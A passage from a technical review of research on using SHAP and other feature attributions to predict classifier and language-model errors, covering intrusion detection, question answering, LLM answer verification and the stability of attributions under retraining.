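### The result as a review budget

Suppose a classifier makes 300 errors in 10,000 predictions, and a reviewer checks everything that scores above the strict threshold. With the CIC-IDS-2017 rates, the reviewer's workload would be:

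| Score | Errors caught | False flags | Predictions to check | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP predictor | 161 | 485 | 646 | 139 |
| Probability predictor | 153 | 485 | 638 | 147 |
| Probability gap | 120 | 485 | 605 | 180 |

Checking 605 random predictions would find about 18 errors, so even the probability gap is far better than chance. Each error found takes about five checks with the probability gap and about four with either error predictor.

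The threshold holds the false flags at 485, so the probability predictor needs only 33 more checks than the gap to find 33 more errors. The SHAP predictor finds eight more errors than the probability predictor. The gain predictor, with its constant columns, would find 155 errors, two more than the probability predictor. If the reviewer corrects every error found, accuracy rises from 97% to 98.2% with the gap, 98.5% with the probability predictor and 98.6% with the SHAP predictor.

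With the ACI-IoT-2023 rates, the SHAP and probability predictors would both catch 168 errors and the probability gap 159.

Eight errors in 10,000 predictions might justify the trouble if each one is expensive, as with a missed fraud. False flags are a bigger problem for network packets. A million packets would produce 48,500 of them at this threshold, far more than any team could check by hand, so an operator would need a much stricter one. Tran and colleagues don't give results for stricter thresholds, where the ranking of the predictors could be different. They also balanced normal and attack packets, while most real traffic is normal, and the share of errors caught depends on which kinds of error are common.

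### Attacks of an unknown kind

Tran and colleagues also used the scores for open-set detection, which means recognising inputs from a class absent from training. For CIC-IDS-2017 they removed denial-of-service attacks, which overwhelm a server with requests, and for ACI-IoT-2023 they removed Slowloris, which ties up a server by keeping many connections open. They then mixed the removed packets with an equal number from the error predictor's test set. A good score should be higher for the removed packets, even though the error predictors were trained only on mistakes about known classes.

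| Score | CIC-IDS-2017: AUROC | CIC-IDS-2017: TP@TN=.95 | ACI-IoT-2023: AUROC | ACI-IoT-2023: TP@TN=.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability gap | 0.710 | 0.212 | 0.916 | 0.435 |
| Entropy | 0.723 | 0.212 | 0.919 | 0.462 |
| Probability predictor | 0.728 | 0.145 | 0.921 | 0.489 |
| SHAP predictor | 0.745 | 0.145 | 0.938 | 0.590 |
| Gain predictor | 0.725 | 0.142 | 0.921 | 0.469 |

These results are the study's best evidence for attributions. The SHAP predictor's AUROC is 0.017 higher than the probability predictor's on both datasets, while the gain predictor's differs from the probability predictor's by 0.003 or less. On ACI-IoT-2023, the SHAP predictor also detects ten percentage points more of the unknown packets at the strict threshold, compared with a reference value of two points.

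The exception is the strict threshold on CIC-IDS-2017, where the SHAP predictor catches 14.5% of the unknown packets, compared with 21.2% for the plain probability gap. A random score would catch 5%. Tran and colleagues conclude that the SHAP predictor "outperforms all other methods across both datasets" in open-set detection, but that is true only for AUROC.

The make-up of the test may explain part of this reversal. The error predictor's test set has five correct predictions for every error, so one in six of the known packets is misclassified. An error predictor is supposed to give those packets high scores, but here each one it flags counts as a false alarm. At the threshold where the SHAP predictor flags 5% of correct CIC-IDS-2017 predictions, it also flags 53.6% of the errors, for a total of 13.1% of all known packets. The threshold has to rise until only 5% of known packets are flagged,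 and the predictor then misses some unknown packets. The probability gap flags fewer errors, and 10.9% of known packets in total, so its threshold rises less. With a more realistic error rate of 3%, the SHAP predictor would flag only 6.5% of known packets at the original threshold, and the problem would nearly disappear.

This handicap cannot fully explain the result, because the error predictors also had it on ACI-IoT-2023 and still beat the probability gap there. The removed attacks also differ between the two datasets. Denial-of-service packets may resemble the distributed denial-of-service packets in CIC-IDS-2017, which come from the same kind of attack launched from many machines at once. If so, XGBoost could confidently label the former as the latter. An operator might not mind that mistake much, because the packet would still raise an alarm.

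The advantage on AUROC may also come from the raw score of the predicted class, which is simpler to obtain than attributions. An unknown attack might produce low raw scores for every class. This would not be visible in the probabilities, but it would affect the attributions, because they add up to the predicted class's raw score, apart from a constant for each class. Adding that raw score to the probability predictor as one extra column would show whether the other 11 numbers matter.

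The results are also limited because each dataset has only one type of unknown attack. More Slowloris packets would make the Slowloris figure more precise but would not show how well the SHAP predictor works on other new attacks. Holding out each attack class in turn and comparing the predictors on all of them would be more informative, and the existing data allow it.

### Second-step classifiers

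The idea of using attributions as input to a second model predates the intrusion study. Arslan and colleagues credit it to a 2018 master's thesis by Lin, who proposed filtering out false alarms with a model trained on SHAP values and found that this model did better than one trained on the original features.

In 2022, Arslan and colleagues ran experiments on nine two-class datasets, seven public and two from a bank. The tasks included predicting income, loan repayment and card fraud. A gradient-boosted tree model made the first prediction, and a neural network then used that prediction's SHAP values to predict the class again. They tested the network separately on the first model's positive and negative predictions.

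A positive prediction is wrong exactly when the true class is negative, so classifying the positive predictions again is the same task as predicting which of them are errors. The network is therefore an error predictor with attributions as its only inputs. The researchers compared it with the first model alone and with a second-step network that received the original features instead.

They judged all three by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. The network with SHAP values had the best F1 on seven of the nine datasets, both for positive and for negative predictions. The gains over the first model alone were mostly small, with a median of 0.34 points for positive predictions and 0.38 for negative ones, on a scale of 0 to 100. The largest was on a bank's marketing data, where F1 rose from 60.04 to 62.11 when the network reconsidered the negative predictions.

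Arslan and colleagues also report the balanced classification rate, which is the average of the accuracies on the two classes. For positive predictions, they write that the SHAP network came first on six datasets, but their table shows five.

To test for significance, they ranked the three methods on each dataset and compared the average ranks. The F1 scores in their tables give these averages, where 1 is best:

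| Method | Positive predictions | Negative predictions |
|---|---|---|
| First model alone | 2.11 | 2.22 |
| Second step with original features | 2.56 | 2.56 |
| Second step with SHAP values | 1.33 | 1.22 |

With three methods and nine datasets, two average ranks must differ by at least 0.97 to be significant at the 10% level, which the researchers chose. The SHAP network's average rank is better than the first model's by 0.78 for positive predictions, which is not significant, and by 1.00 for negative predictions, which is barely significant. Neither difference would be significant at the more common 5% level, which requires 1.10. The ranks also don't reflect the size of a gain, so a win by 0.1 points counts as much as a win by two points.

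Their choice of thresholds favors the two-step methods. They tried nine thresholds, from 0.1 to 0.9, for each model and reported the best score, so the first model alone had nine chances at a good result, while each two-step method had 81 combinations. They didn't choose the thresholds on separate data, so some of the advantage over the first model is probably luck. A gain of a third of a point could easily disappear if the thresholds were chosen beforehand.

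The comparison between the two second-step networks doesn't have this problem, since both had 81 tries, and the SHAP network was significantly better than the one with original features. But the network with original features was a weak baseline. On one of the bank's datasets, it lowered F1 from 90.38 to 78.82 when it reclassified the positive predictions. The SHAP network had an advantage because it could recover the boosted trees' score by adding up its inputs.

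The clustering study by Arslan and colleagues, in which clusters matched true and false alarms only weakly on census and fraud data, also covered two credit datasets. The researchers measured the match there with adjusted mutual information, which is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for one no better than chance. The values were 0.024 and 0.030 with attributions, compared with 0.004 and −0.010 with the original features, so attributions helped but the match was again very weak.

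### Attributions as features for better predictions

Other researchers have added attributions to the inputs of a second model to improve the predictions themselves. Their results are only indirect evidence about error prediction. If the second model predicts the class more accurately than the first, it has corrected some of the first model's errors, so its inputs must help locate them.

In *Shapley-based feature augmentation*, Antwarg, Galed and colleagues (2023) add a first model's out-of-fold predictions and the Shapley values of those predictions to the original features. They report that the method beat several other ways of adding features on multiple public datasets.

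Of the tree-model studies here, this design has the most suitable inputs for an error predictor because the second model gets the original features, the first model's output and the attributions together. Its advantage over ordinary features could come from the first model's predictions, the attributions, or both.

*XStacking* (Garouani, Barhrhouj and Teste, 2025) uses several first-stage models. Ordinary stacking gives their predictions to a second-stage model, while XStacking gives it their SHAP values instead. With three first-stage models and 12 features, the second-stage model would get 36 inputs instead of three.

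Garouani and colleagues compared XStacking with ordinary stacking on 17 classification and 12 regression datasets. The first stage included decision trees, linear models and neural networks, and the second was either a support vector machine or XGBoost. For classification, XStacking was at least as accurate as ordinary stacking on 16 of 17 datasets with the support vector machine and on 14 of 17 with XGBoost. The improvement was 5.9% on a dataset of vehicle types and 2.6% on census data. For regression with the support vector machine, XStacking did better on 11 of 12 datasets, and in one case it cut the mean squared error from 22.4 to 11.3. Across all the tasks, the improvements were significant at the 1% level.

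XStacking's gains are larger than those in the error-prediction studies, but its comparison with ordinary stacking is uneven. In ordinary stacking, the second stage receives only the first-stage models' predictions, so it can't distinguish two cases with the same predictions, even if one is a 20-year-old student and the other a retired engineer. SHAP values let the second stage tell them apart, but so would the original features, which need no extra computation. XStacking's gains therefore combine the benefit of having information about the case itself with any benefit specific to attributions. Although the text mentions cross-validation, the published algorithm also computes the SHAP values on the first-stage models' training data, which an error predictor should not do.

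The quality of an explanation may also help identify a classifier's mistakes. In *Explainability-based Metrics to Help Cyber Operators Find and Correct Misclassified Cyberattacks*, Duraz, Espes and colleagues (2023) studied two measures of explanation quality, completeness and correctness, in intrusion detection systems. Both seemed highly correlated with the system's prediction results, and the researchers suggest using them to direct operators to attacks that the system missed or mislabelled. A follow-up could check whether the correlation holds among predictions with the same confidence. In drug discovery, where tree models are popular, *Improving Machine Learning Classification Predictions through SHAP and Features Analysis Interpretation* (Rastelli and Pinzi, 2025) also describes misclassification as an obstacle to using the models and SHAP as one of the proposed remedies.

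## Results with language models on text

Ye and Durrett measured how much attributions add to an otherwise identical error predictor for text, which the tree-model studies don't establish. As their base classifier, they trained RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, to answer questions by selecting a span of words from a passage. They trained it on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, and tested on three other datasets. TriviaQA has trivia questions with web pages as passages, HotpotQA has questions that can take several steps to answer, and adversarial SQuAD adds a misleading sentence to the end of each passage.

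The answers were much worse on the new data. Their F1 score, which here measures word overlap with the correct answers on a scale of 0 to 100, fell from 92.2 on SQuAD to 68.0 on adversarial SQuAD, 66.3 on HotpotQA and 62.1 on TriviaQA.

### Attributions grouped by part of speech

Ye and Durrett computed each word's attribution separately with Kernel SHAP and with LIME, an older method that also fits a weighted regression to the model's outputs on partly masked inputs. They grouped the words by segment (question, passage or answer) and by 25 parts of speech, and used each group's total attribution as a feature. For example, if the words in "Who founded Acme?" have attributions of 0.10, 0.15 and 0.40, the features for question words, verbs and proper nouns in the question have those values, and the feature for the whole question is their sum, 0.65.

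Adding a total for each segment makes 78 columns. The full error predictor also has the five highest answer probabilities, the lengths of the passage and the answer, and the same 78 groups without attributions, which makes 163 inputs. The baseline has only the 85 inputs that aren't attributions, so a difference between the two comes from the attributions.

Both are random forests, trained on 500 labelled examples in each of the 20 random splits and tested on the rest. For the question-answering datasets, the score is the area under the curve of average F1 against coverage. On adversarial SQuAD, a random order would score 68.0, the average F1, and a perfect order could score at most 94. The limit of $a/c$ at coverage $c$ applies here too, with the average F1 as $a$, so the maximum area is $a(1 - \ln a)$.

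| Dataset | Highest probability | Baseline | With SHAP | With LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial SQuAD | 70.9 | 77.4 | 82.9 | 83.9 |
| TriviaQA | 76.7 | 77.6 | 78.2 | 78.7 |
| HotpotQA | 75.7 | 76.6 | 77.8 | 78.2 |
| QNLI | 41.2 | 82.0 | 81.9 | 82.6 |
| MRPC | 50.0 | 79.3 | 80.7 | 81.0 |

SHAP attributions added 5.5 points on adversarial SQuAD, with a standard deviation of 1.3 across the splits. The gains on TriviaQA and HotpotQA were small, at 0.6 and 1.2 points, but fairly consistent, with standard deviations of no more than 0.4.

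QNLI and MRPC are two-class tasks, and their scores are ordinary AUROCs multiplied by 100. The task in QNLI is to judge whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, and in MRPC whether two sentences have the same meaning. The base model was trained on a related task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and was right only 50.5% of the time on QNLI and 57.2% on MRPC. Its confidence didn't help either, and on QNLI its wrong predictions tended to have higher probabilities than its correct ones. The baseline still reached 82.0 on QNLI because its word groups for these tasks also separate words that occur in both texts from words that don't, and this overlap is a strong clue to the right answer. The base model provided so little useful information that SHAP attributions added nothing on QNLI and 1.4 points on MRPC.

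### Why the gain is large with distractors

Suppose a passage says that Marie Curie studied physics in Paris, and an added sentence says that Pierre Dupont studied physics in Lyon. Asked where Marie Curie studied physics, a model that matches "studied physics" and gives little weight to the name may answer "Lyon" with high confidence. The proper nouns in the question then have low attributions, which distinguishes this answer from an equally confident correct one.

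The random forests used this pattern. On adversarial SQuAD, the most important input was the attribution of proper nouns in the question, and the highest answer probability came third. On TriviaQA and HotpotQA, the highest probability came first. The distractors cause one systematic kind of error that shows up in the attributions but not in the model's confidence, and attributions should help most under that condition. Every passage in adversarial SQuAD contains a distractor, however, so the 5.5 points are weak evidence of how much attributions help on data where distractors are rare.

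If the base model can be retrained, fine-tuning it on the labeled examples often works better than using them to train an error predictor. Ye and Durrett fine-tuned RoBERTa on the same 500 examples and ranked its new answers by their highest probability. This scored 92.7 on adversarial SQuAD, compared with 83.9 for the best error predictor, and 82.5 compared with 78.2 on HotpotQA. On TriviaQA, fine-tuning scored slightly lower, 77.6 compared with 78.7.

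LIME did better than SHAP on all five datasets, by 0.3 to 1.0 points. Ye and Durrett suggest that this is because the two methods weight masked inputs differently. Kernel SHAP gives a high weight to inputs with only a few words left, and a passage reduced to three words is hardly a meaningful test of a question-answering model. LIME gives most weight to inputs close to the original. Sampling error is another possible reason, since a passage can have well over a hundred words and Ye and Durrett drew only 2,048 masked versions of it.

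### More labels and new datasets

In Ye and Durrett's results with LIME, the expected decline in the gain as labels accumulate appears on only one dataset, MRPC. The table shows the gain over the baseline in points:

| Dataset | 100 labels | 300 labels | 500 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial SQuAD | 3.7 | 6.7 | 6.5 |
| TriviaQA | 1.1 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| HotpotQA | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| QNLI | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
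| MRPC | 6.7 | 2.4 | 1.7 |

On adversarial SQuAD, the gain grew with the number of labeled examples, presumably because the forest needed more than 100 to learn the pattern. All of these sample sizes are small, so the gain might still fade with thousands of labels.

Error predictors trained on one dataset often failed on another. The LIME version transferred between TriviaQA and HotpotQA, where it beat the model's highest probability by 1.2 to 1.3 points. It did worse than the highest probability, by 1.6 to 4.3 points, when transferred in either direction between adversarial SQuAD and the other two datasets. The forest trained on adversarial SQuAD had learned a rule specific to distractors. Ye and Durrett also found no sign of transfer between QNLI and MRPC.

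Error predictors transferred better to distractors when their training data included ordinary SQuAD questions. One trained on 1,000 ordinary SQuAD questions and 1,000 TriviaQA questions scored 90.9 on a mixture of ordinary and adversarial SQuAD, compared with 85.3 for the baseline. This is an easier test, because the base model gets most of the ordinary questions right, so the error predictor can raise its score by telling the two halves of the mixture apart.

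### CATfOOD

In *CATFOOD*, Sachdeva, Tutek and Gurevych (2023) changed both the base model and the error predictor. They added tens of thousands of question-answer pairs to RoBERTa's training data, generated by larger language models as variations on SQuAD questions. They also gave the error predictor ten columns that summarise RoBERTa's internal representations of the most important words, because summing attributions by part of speech discards the words' meaning. They tried four kinds of attribution that take less computation, based on attention weights and gradients, and tested everything on six new datasets.

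SHAP features helped less when the base model was better trained. For the original RoBERTa, an error predictor with SHAP features beat one that had only the model's confidence by an average of 6.3 points over the five ordinary datasets. For a RoBERTa trained with extra questions from the model Flan-UL2, the average gain was 1.5 points, and on HotpotQA the SHAP features made the predictor slightly worse. The gains on adversarial SQuAD were still large, at 15.8 and 10.5 points.

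Even these figures overstate the contribution of the attributions, because the confidence-only version also lacks the other handcrafted inputs. The four attribution methods that need less computation than SHAP give a rough idea of the size of the overstatement. On the five ordinary datasets, all four came within 1.6 points of SHAP for the original RoBERTa, although they divide the credit between words differently. Most of the gain there probably comes from inputs that all the versions share. On adversarial SQuAD, SHAP scored 84.3 and the others about 78, so the exact division of credit did matter. With SHAP, the ten new columns added about three points on adversarial SQuAD and at most 0.3 elsewhere.

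### Answers written by large language models

RoBERTa selects an answer from the passage, so there is an obvious score to explain, but large language models write their answers one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the explained quantity could then be the score of one token, the probability of the whole answer or its correctness, and that a feature could be a token, a sentence or a document.

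The error predictor in *TPA* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) closely resembles Ye and Durrett's method and flags answers that are inconsistent with the documents supplied to the model. It tracks how the probability of each answer token changes from one layer to the next and divides that probability among seven sources, including the question, the documents, the earlier part of the answer and the layers that store knowledge from training. The sources act in a fixed order, so the shares are not Shapley values and more closely resemble attributions from the Saabas method for trees. Lu and colleagues average each source's shares within each of 18 parts of speech and train XGBoost on the resulting 126 features.

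Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, predict whether single steps of a model's written reasoning are wrong. They replace parts of Llama 3.1 8B with substitutes whose internal features are easier to interpret, then build an attribution graph showing which features and input tokens contributed to each step. A boosted-tree classifier uses properties of the graph, such as its density and how strongly its features are active, to make the prediction.

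| Study | Model or task | Best baseline (AUROC) | With attributions (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | 0.761 | 0.787 |
| | Llama 2 13B | 0.851 | 0.868 |
| | Llama 3 8B | 0.826 | 0.821 |
| | Mistral 7B | 0.842 | 0.910 |
| | Qwen3 8B | 0.792 | 0.824 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Boolean logic | 0.588 | 0.759 |
| | Arithmetic | 0.765 | 0.925 |
| | School maths problems | 0.626 | 0.702 |

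The baselines in the first study include detectors that use the model's internal activity and other language models acting as judges. For Mistral and Qwen3, the only baselines were two such detectors. The baselines in the second study are confidence scores and small classifiers trained on the model's internal states.

Neither study has a baseline like Ye and Durrett's, with the same inputs minus the attributions. The seven shares that Lu and colleagues use add up to the token's probability, so XGBoost can recover the average confidence for each part of speech. The columns for a missing part of speech contain zeros, which also shows, for instance, whether the answer includes any numbers. A suitable control would use the eighteen average probabilities, one per part of speech, plus the word counts. Zhao and colleagues come closer to such a control. Their inputs include the final probability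 and its entropy, and removing the whole group that contains them lowered the AUROC on arithmetic from 0.925 to 0.896, still far above the best baseline. The graphs therefore contain information about errors that the model's confidence lacks, at least for arithmetic.

Grouping by part of speech, as in the earlier work, also works well here. In all seven of Lu and colleagues' comparisons, it gave a higher F1 than averaging over all tokens, by 1.8 to 4.6 points on the larger of their two benchmarks. The problems with transfer also recur. For numbers, a large attribution share from the final normalisation layer indicated an error in Llama 2 7B but a correct answer in Llama 2 13B. Zhao and colleagues' classifier scored 0.570 on school maths after training on arithmetic, below the best baseline, and 0.706 after training on all three tasks together.

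In a recent parallel to the distractor result, Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When the Wrong Key Wins*, asked models to choose between two people who fit part of a description. One description was of a musician on the Warner Bros. label who was not associated with the All-Stars. The model wrongly chose Eric Clapton, who was associated with them, over Rod Stewart, possibly because it associates the label more strongly with Clapton. Their detector removes the most influential keyword and measures how the answer changes. It reached an AUROC of 0.910 on questions about facts the model can recall, and they found it most informative when misleading context causes the error.

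Removing a keyword shifted the preference between the two answers by 0.453 on average when the model was wrong and by 0.500 when it was right, so the size of a keyword's influence does not identify errors by itself. Conflict between keywords was a better sign of error, since 19.3% of keyword pairs pushed in opposite directions in wrong answers, compared with 13.7% in right ones. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar limit for a different kind of attribution, which identifies whether an answer came from the supplied text or from the model's training. Using the wrong source raised the risk of error by 30% to 70%, but using the right one did not guarantee a correct answer.

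### Cost compared with trees

Ye and Durrett ran RoBERTa 2,048 times to explain each question and about 512 times for each QNLI or MRPC example. Explaining the 500 training questions alone took about a million runs. For Sachdeva and colleagues, SHAP took three to four days per experiment, while the methods based on attention and gradients took one to two hours.

A model of 1,000 trees with a depth of 10 makes about 10,000 comparisons to classify a row. TreeSHAP needs about $10^8$ operations to explain that prediction, 10,000 times as many, but this still takes only a fraction of a second. One run of RoBERTa on a 200-token passage takes roughly $2 \times 10^{10}$ multiplications, so 2,048 runs take about $4 \times 10^{13}$, some 400,000 times as many operations as TreeSHAP needs.

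Larger models need more compute per run, and generating a new answer for every masked input multiplies that compute. Scoring the original answer instead takes only one run per masked input. Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, applied Kernel SHAP to language models that return probabilities for a fixed list of options in a single run. Up to 512 runs per text were feasible with these models, but that covers every subset of words only for texts of nine words or fewer.

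*RePPL* (2025) calls Shapley-style attribution intractable for detecting errors in real time. *TokenShapley* (2025) computes exact values without sampling by using a nearest-neighbour model, whose structure allows a shortcut similar to the one TreeSHAP uses for trees, but the values then describe that model rather than the language model. Other detectors don't use Shapley values. *Grad Detect* (2026) uses the gradients of each layer, which take one forward and one backward pass to compute, and beats confidence scores by 3 to 8 percentage points. Lu and colleagues' method takes about 20 seconds per answer on one graphics processor and requires access to the model's internals.

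A fair test of perturbation-based attributions would give the baseline the same computing budget. With hundreds of runs per question, a baseline could ask the model the same question many times and measure how often its answers agree.

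## Checking whether the attributions are stable

*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) describes how Kernel SHAP attributions can differ between random seeds even when the model and input are fixed. Exact computation removes this variation, but the attributions still change with retraining, small changes to the input, and changes to the background data. Correlated features make these changes larger, because credit can shift from one feature to another while the model's predictions stay the same.

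An error predictor relies on attributions having the same relationship to errors over time. If an income attribution of 0.8 was associated with errors in the training data, it must also be associated with errors in next month's data.

### Identical predictions, different attributions

Suppose a bank's data contain each customer's income in two identical columns. The bank's model splits only on the first column. The bank then retrains with another random seed, and the new model splits only on the second. Both models give every customer the same score. For a customer whose income adds 1.2 to the raw score, the attributions of the two columns are (1.2, 0) under the first model and (0, 1.2) under the second.

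Suppose an error predictor trained on the first model has learned that a high income attribution goes with correct predictions, and estimates the log-odds of an error as $0.5 - 3\phi_1$. For this customer that is −3.1, or a 4% chance of error. Under the twin, $\phi_1$ is 0 and the estimate rises to 62%, although the prediction and its probability are unchanged. Every other customer also gets 62%, because $\phi_1$ is 0 for all of them, so the AUROC falls to 0.5.

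Interventional attributions don't prevent the swap, even though they depend only on the model's input-output function and the background data, as *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) points out. The two models agree on real customers, but the interventional rule also creates rows with one customer's income in the first column and another's in the second, and the models disagree on those rows.

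Using the true conditional expectation would avoid the problem. Knowing either column reveals the other, so whichever column comes first gets the full 1.2 and the second gets nothing. Averaging the two orders gives 0.6 each under both models. But this requires estimating how all the features depend on each other, which TreeSHAP doesn't do. Adding the two columns' attributions is much easier and gives 1.2 under both models.

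### Retraining with correlated features

Exact duplicate features are easy to find and remove, but near-duplicates are common. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, trained 50 XGBoost models on a breast cancer dataset with 30 measurements of each tumour and ranked the features by their average absolute SHAP value. Two features, worst perimeter and worst area, have a correlation of 0.98, and their order flipped between models 48% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. Of the 435 pairs of features, 37% flipped more than 10% of the time. Part of this came from giving each model different training and test rows, and the share was 23% when every model had the same rows and only the random seed changed.

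Correlation alone does not cause flips. The mean area and the mean number of concave points have a correlation of 0.82, but their order flipped only 2% of the time because one of them matters more. If $\Delta$ is the average difference in importance between two features and $\sigma$ is its standard deviation across retrained models, the flip rate is approximately $\Phi(-\Delta/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. When the features are equally important, $\Delta$ is 0 and the rate is 50%.

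*First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) reports that boosting makes this worse. Each tree fits what the earlier trees left unexplained. If the first tree splits on perimeter, it removes part of the signal that perimeter and area share. What remains slightly favours perimeter, so later trees tend to choose it again. The effect is stronger in larger models. On simulated data with a correlation of 0.9, the stability of the importance ranking was 0.958 for an ordinary tuned model and 0.938 for a single model with about 15,000 trees. Averaging the attributions of independently trained models raised the stability to about 0.977. The trees in a random forest don't depend on each other, so the credit evens out between correlated features as the forest grows.

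Caraker and colleagues prove that when features are correlated, no feature ranking based on a single model can at once reflect the model, stay stable under retraining and order every pair of features. They propose averaging attributions over many models and accepting ties. Their method trains 200 models with random settings, keeps those close to the best in accuracy, and averages the attributions of up to 30 that rely on different features. On the breast cancer data, it raised ranking stability from 0.376 to 0.925, while retraining with different seeds and averaging gave 0.862.

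Stable attributions may require averaging over more models than the minimum of 25 that Caraker and colleagues recommend. Averaging 25 models brought the flip rate below 1% on simulated data, but perimeter and area still flipped 30% of the time between averages of 25 models. They report no flips with 50, but they had only 50 models to draw from, so there was probably only one possible average. By their formula, perimeter and area would still flip about 18% of the time between independent averages of 50 models.

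Averaging also creates a mismatch for an error predictor, because averaged attributions add up to the average model's score and not to the score of the classifier in use. One solution is to use the average model as the classifier, averaging the raw scores of, say, 25 models. Its attributions are then exactly the averages of the individual models' attributions. Both predictions and attributions take 25 times as much computation, which is usually manageable for trees.

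Stability has to be measured row by row, because an error predictor uses the attributions of one row at a time, while an importance ranking summarizes all the rows. Caraker and colleagues argue that rankings within single rows are on average at least as unstable as the overall ranking, but they assume that the difference between two features is the same in each row as it is on average, which is often false. For example, if a bank's model relies on income for half of its customers and on debt for the other half, the two features tie in the overall ranking and may swap places with every retraining, even though each customer's attributions barely change.

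Tree depth also affects stability. *On Minimizing the Impact of Dataset Shifts on Actionable Explanations* (2023) added noise to a home-equity credit dataset, retrained decision trees on it and compared the top five features by SHAP before and after. These features were generally less stable for deeper trees, although the opposite held on one of the three similarity measures, and shallow trees could lose their advantage when the noise was large.

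Xiang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *RoSHAP*, use retraining to decide which features to trust. They refit the model on many bootstrap samples and add up each feature's absolute attributions over all rows in each run. If $P_0$ is the share of runs in which the total is 0, $m$ the median of the other totals and $s$ the standard deviation of all the totals, the feature's score is

$$(1 - P_0)\,\frac{m^2}{s}.$$

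They tested this on simulated data with 600 rows and 1,000 features, only ten of which carried signal. With 1,000 bootstrap runs, eight of the ten were among the 12 highest-scoring features, and using only ten runs worked equally well. With a single model's SHAP values, five of the ten were in the top 12 according to the paper's table (four according to its text), and the strongest of the ten had an attribution of 0. On leukaemia data with 72 patients and 7,129 gene measurements, three models trained on different splits all classified their test patients perfectly but had different top genes.

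The score could help an analyst decide which attribution columns to give an error predictor, but it penalises duplicates. If each copy of a feature has a total of 1 in half of the runs and 0 in the other half, then $P_0 = 0.5$, $m = 1$ and $s = 0.5$, so each copy scores 1. A single feature whose total is always about 1, with a standard deviation of 0.1, scores 10. An analyst who dropped the low-scoring columns would lose both copies of the feature. Analysts should add correlated columns together before computing the score.

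### Intervals from a few virtual rows

For trees, Zhu and colleagues (2026) give a faster check than retraining the model 100 times. An attribution is a weighted sum of leaf values, so a range of plausible leaf values gives a range of attributions. Their method keeps the tree's splits and the weights fixed and calculates how far each attribution could move if the training data had contained a few more rows.

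Suppose that $n$ of the $N$ training rows in a leaf belong to the class being explained, so that the leaf's value is $n/N$. Adding $m$ virtual rows with unknown labels means the value could be anywhere in the interval

$$\left[\frac{n}{N+m},\ \frac{n+m}{N+m}\right].$$

The width is $m/(N+m)$, so two extra rows matter a lot in a leaf with 10 rows and very little in one with 1,000.

The user chooses only the total number of virtual rows, which is 2 in the reported results. To find the lowest possible value of an attribution, the algorithm places the rows one at a time, each in the leaf where it lowers the attribution most. This finds the best placement because each extra row in the same leaf has less effect than the one before. The algorithm then repeats the search for the highest value. A milder version averages over random placements and gives narrower intervals.

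The worked tree from the section on exact attributions has leaves with 60, 30 and 10 training rows. For the input (1, 1), their weights in the attribution of $x_1$ are −0.6, 0.225 and 0.375. If the leaf values are class shares of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.8, the attribution is −0.06 + 0.1125 + 0.3, or about 0.353. Both virtual rows go to the smallest leaf, so its class share can be anywhere from 8/12 to 10/12. The attribution can therefore be anywhere from 0.303 to 0.365. If every leaf had ten times as many rows, the width of this interval would shrink from 0.063 to 0.007.

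In one of Zhu and colleagues' examples, a decision tree predicts that a patient doesn't have diabetes. The absolute attribution is 0.137 for glucose (interval 0.133 to 0.141) and 0.130 for body mass index (interval 0.122 to 0.135). These intervals overlap, so the order of the two features is uncertain, but both attributions are well above that of age, whose interval ends at 0.073.

To validate the intervals, the researchers retrained each model on 100 bootstrap samples. For every test row, they measured the range of each feature's attribution across the 100 models and computed the rank correlation between these ranges and the interval lengths. For the forests, they also correlated each row's average interval length with its probability gap.

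| Dataset | Rows | Intervals and retraining, single tree | Intervals and retraining, forest | Intervals and probability gap, forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 768 | 0.57 | 0.83 | −0.74 |
| Breast cancer | 569 | 0.36 | 0.92 | −0.46 |
| Ionosphere | 351 | 0.40 | 0.80 | −0.65 |
| Mortality | 14,264 | 0.55 | 0.90 | −0.72 |

The correlations are high for forests and lower for single trees, probably because retraining a single tree also changes its splits, which the intervals hold fixed. In a forest, averaging over 100 trees smooths out much of that change.

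However, the retraining columns compare features within a row, so they show that the intervals identify which features have unstable attributions, while an error predictor needs to know which rows do. Some of the correlation is also unsurprising, because a feature that the model barely uses has a short interval and an attribution that hardly varies between retrainings, whereas a large attribution has more room to vary. Zhu and colleagues don't report how well an attribution's size alone predicts its variation.

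The experiments also don't include boosted trees. A leaf's value in a boosted tree is a correction to the raw score, not a share of training rows, so the interval formula would need a different rule for how far an extra row can change the leaf's value.

### Small changes in the input

A stable attribution should not change much when, for example, a customer's income is 1% higher. Mikriukov, Montavon and Höhne (2026), in *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, tested whether epistemic uncertainty predicts which attributions will change. For a random forest, they measured this uncertainty as the variance of the trees' predicted probabilities. For boosted trees, they estimated it from a separate random forest.

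They ranked the features of each row by absolute attribution, added random noise to the row and ranked them again. Kendall's $\tau$, which measures the agreement between two rankings, is the share of feature pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. With 12 features there are 66 pairs, and a $\tau$ of 0.7 means about ten of them have swapped order.

In their first experiment, the researchers increased the noise in steps and found that average uncertainty rose as average stability fell. This is weak evidence, since more noise would be expected to do both. A later experiment compared individual rows, using 500 test rows per dataset, a random forest with TreeSHAP, and noise between 2% and 20% of each feature's standard deviation. They counted an attribution as stable if $\tau$ was at least 0.7. The shares for all rows in this table follow from their reported precision and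 recall.

| Dataset | Average τ, all rows | Average τ, more certain half | Stable, all rows | Stable, more certain half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine quality | 0.740 | 0.777 | 64% | 74% |
| Dry beans | 0.821 | 0.937 | 81% | 99.6% |
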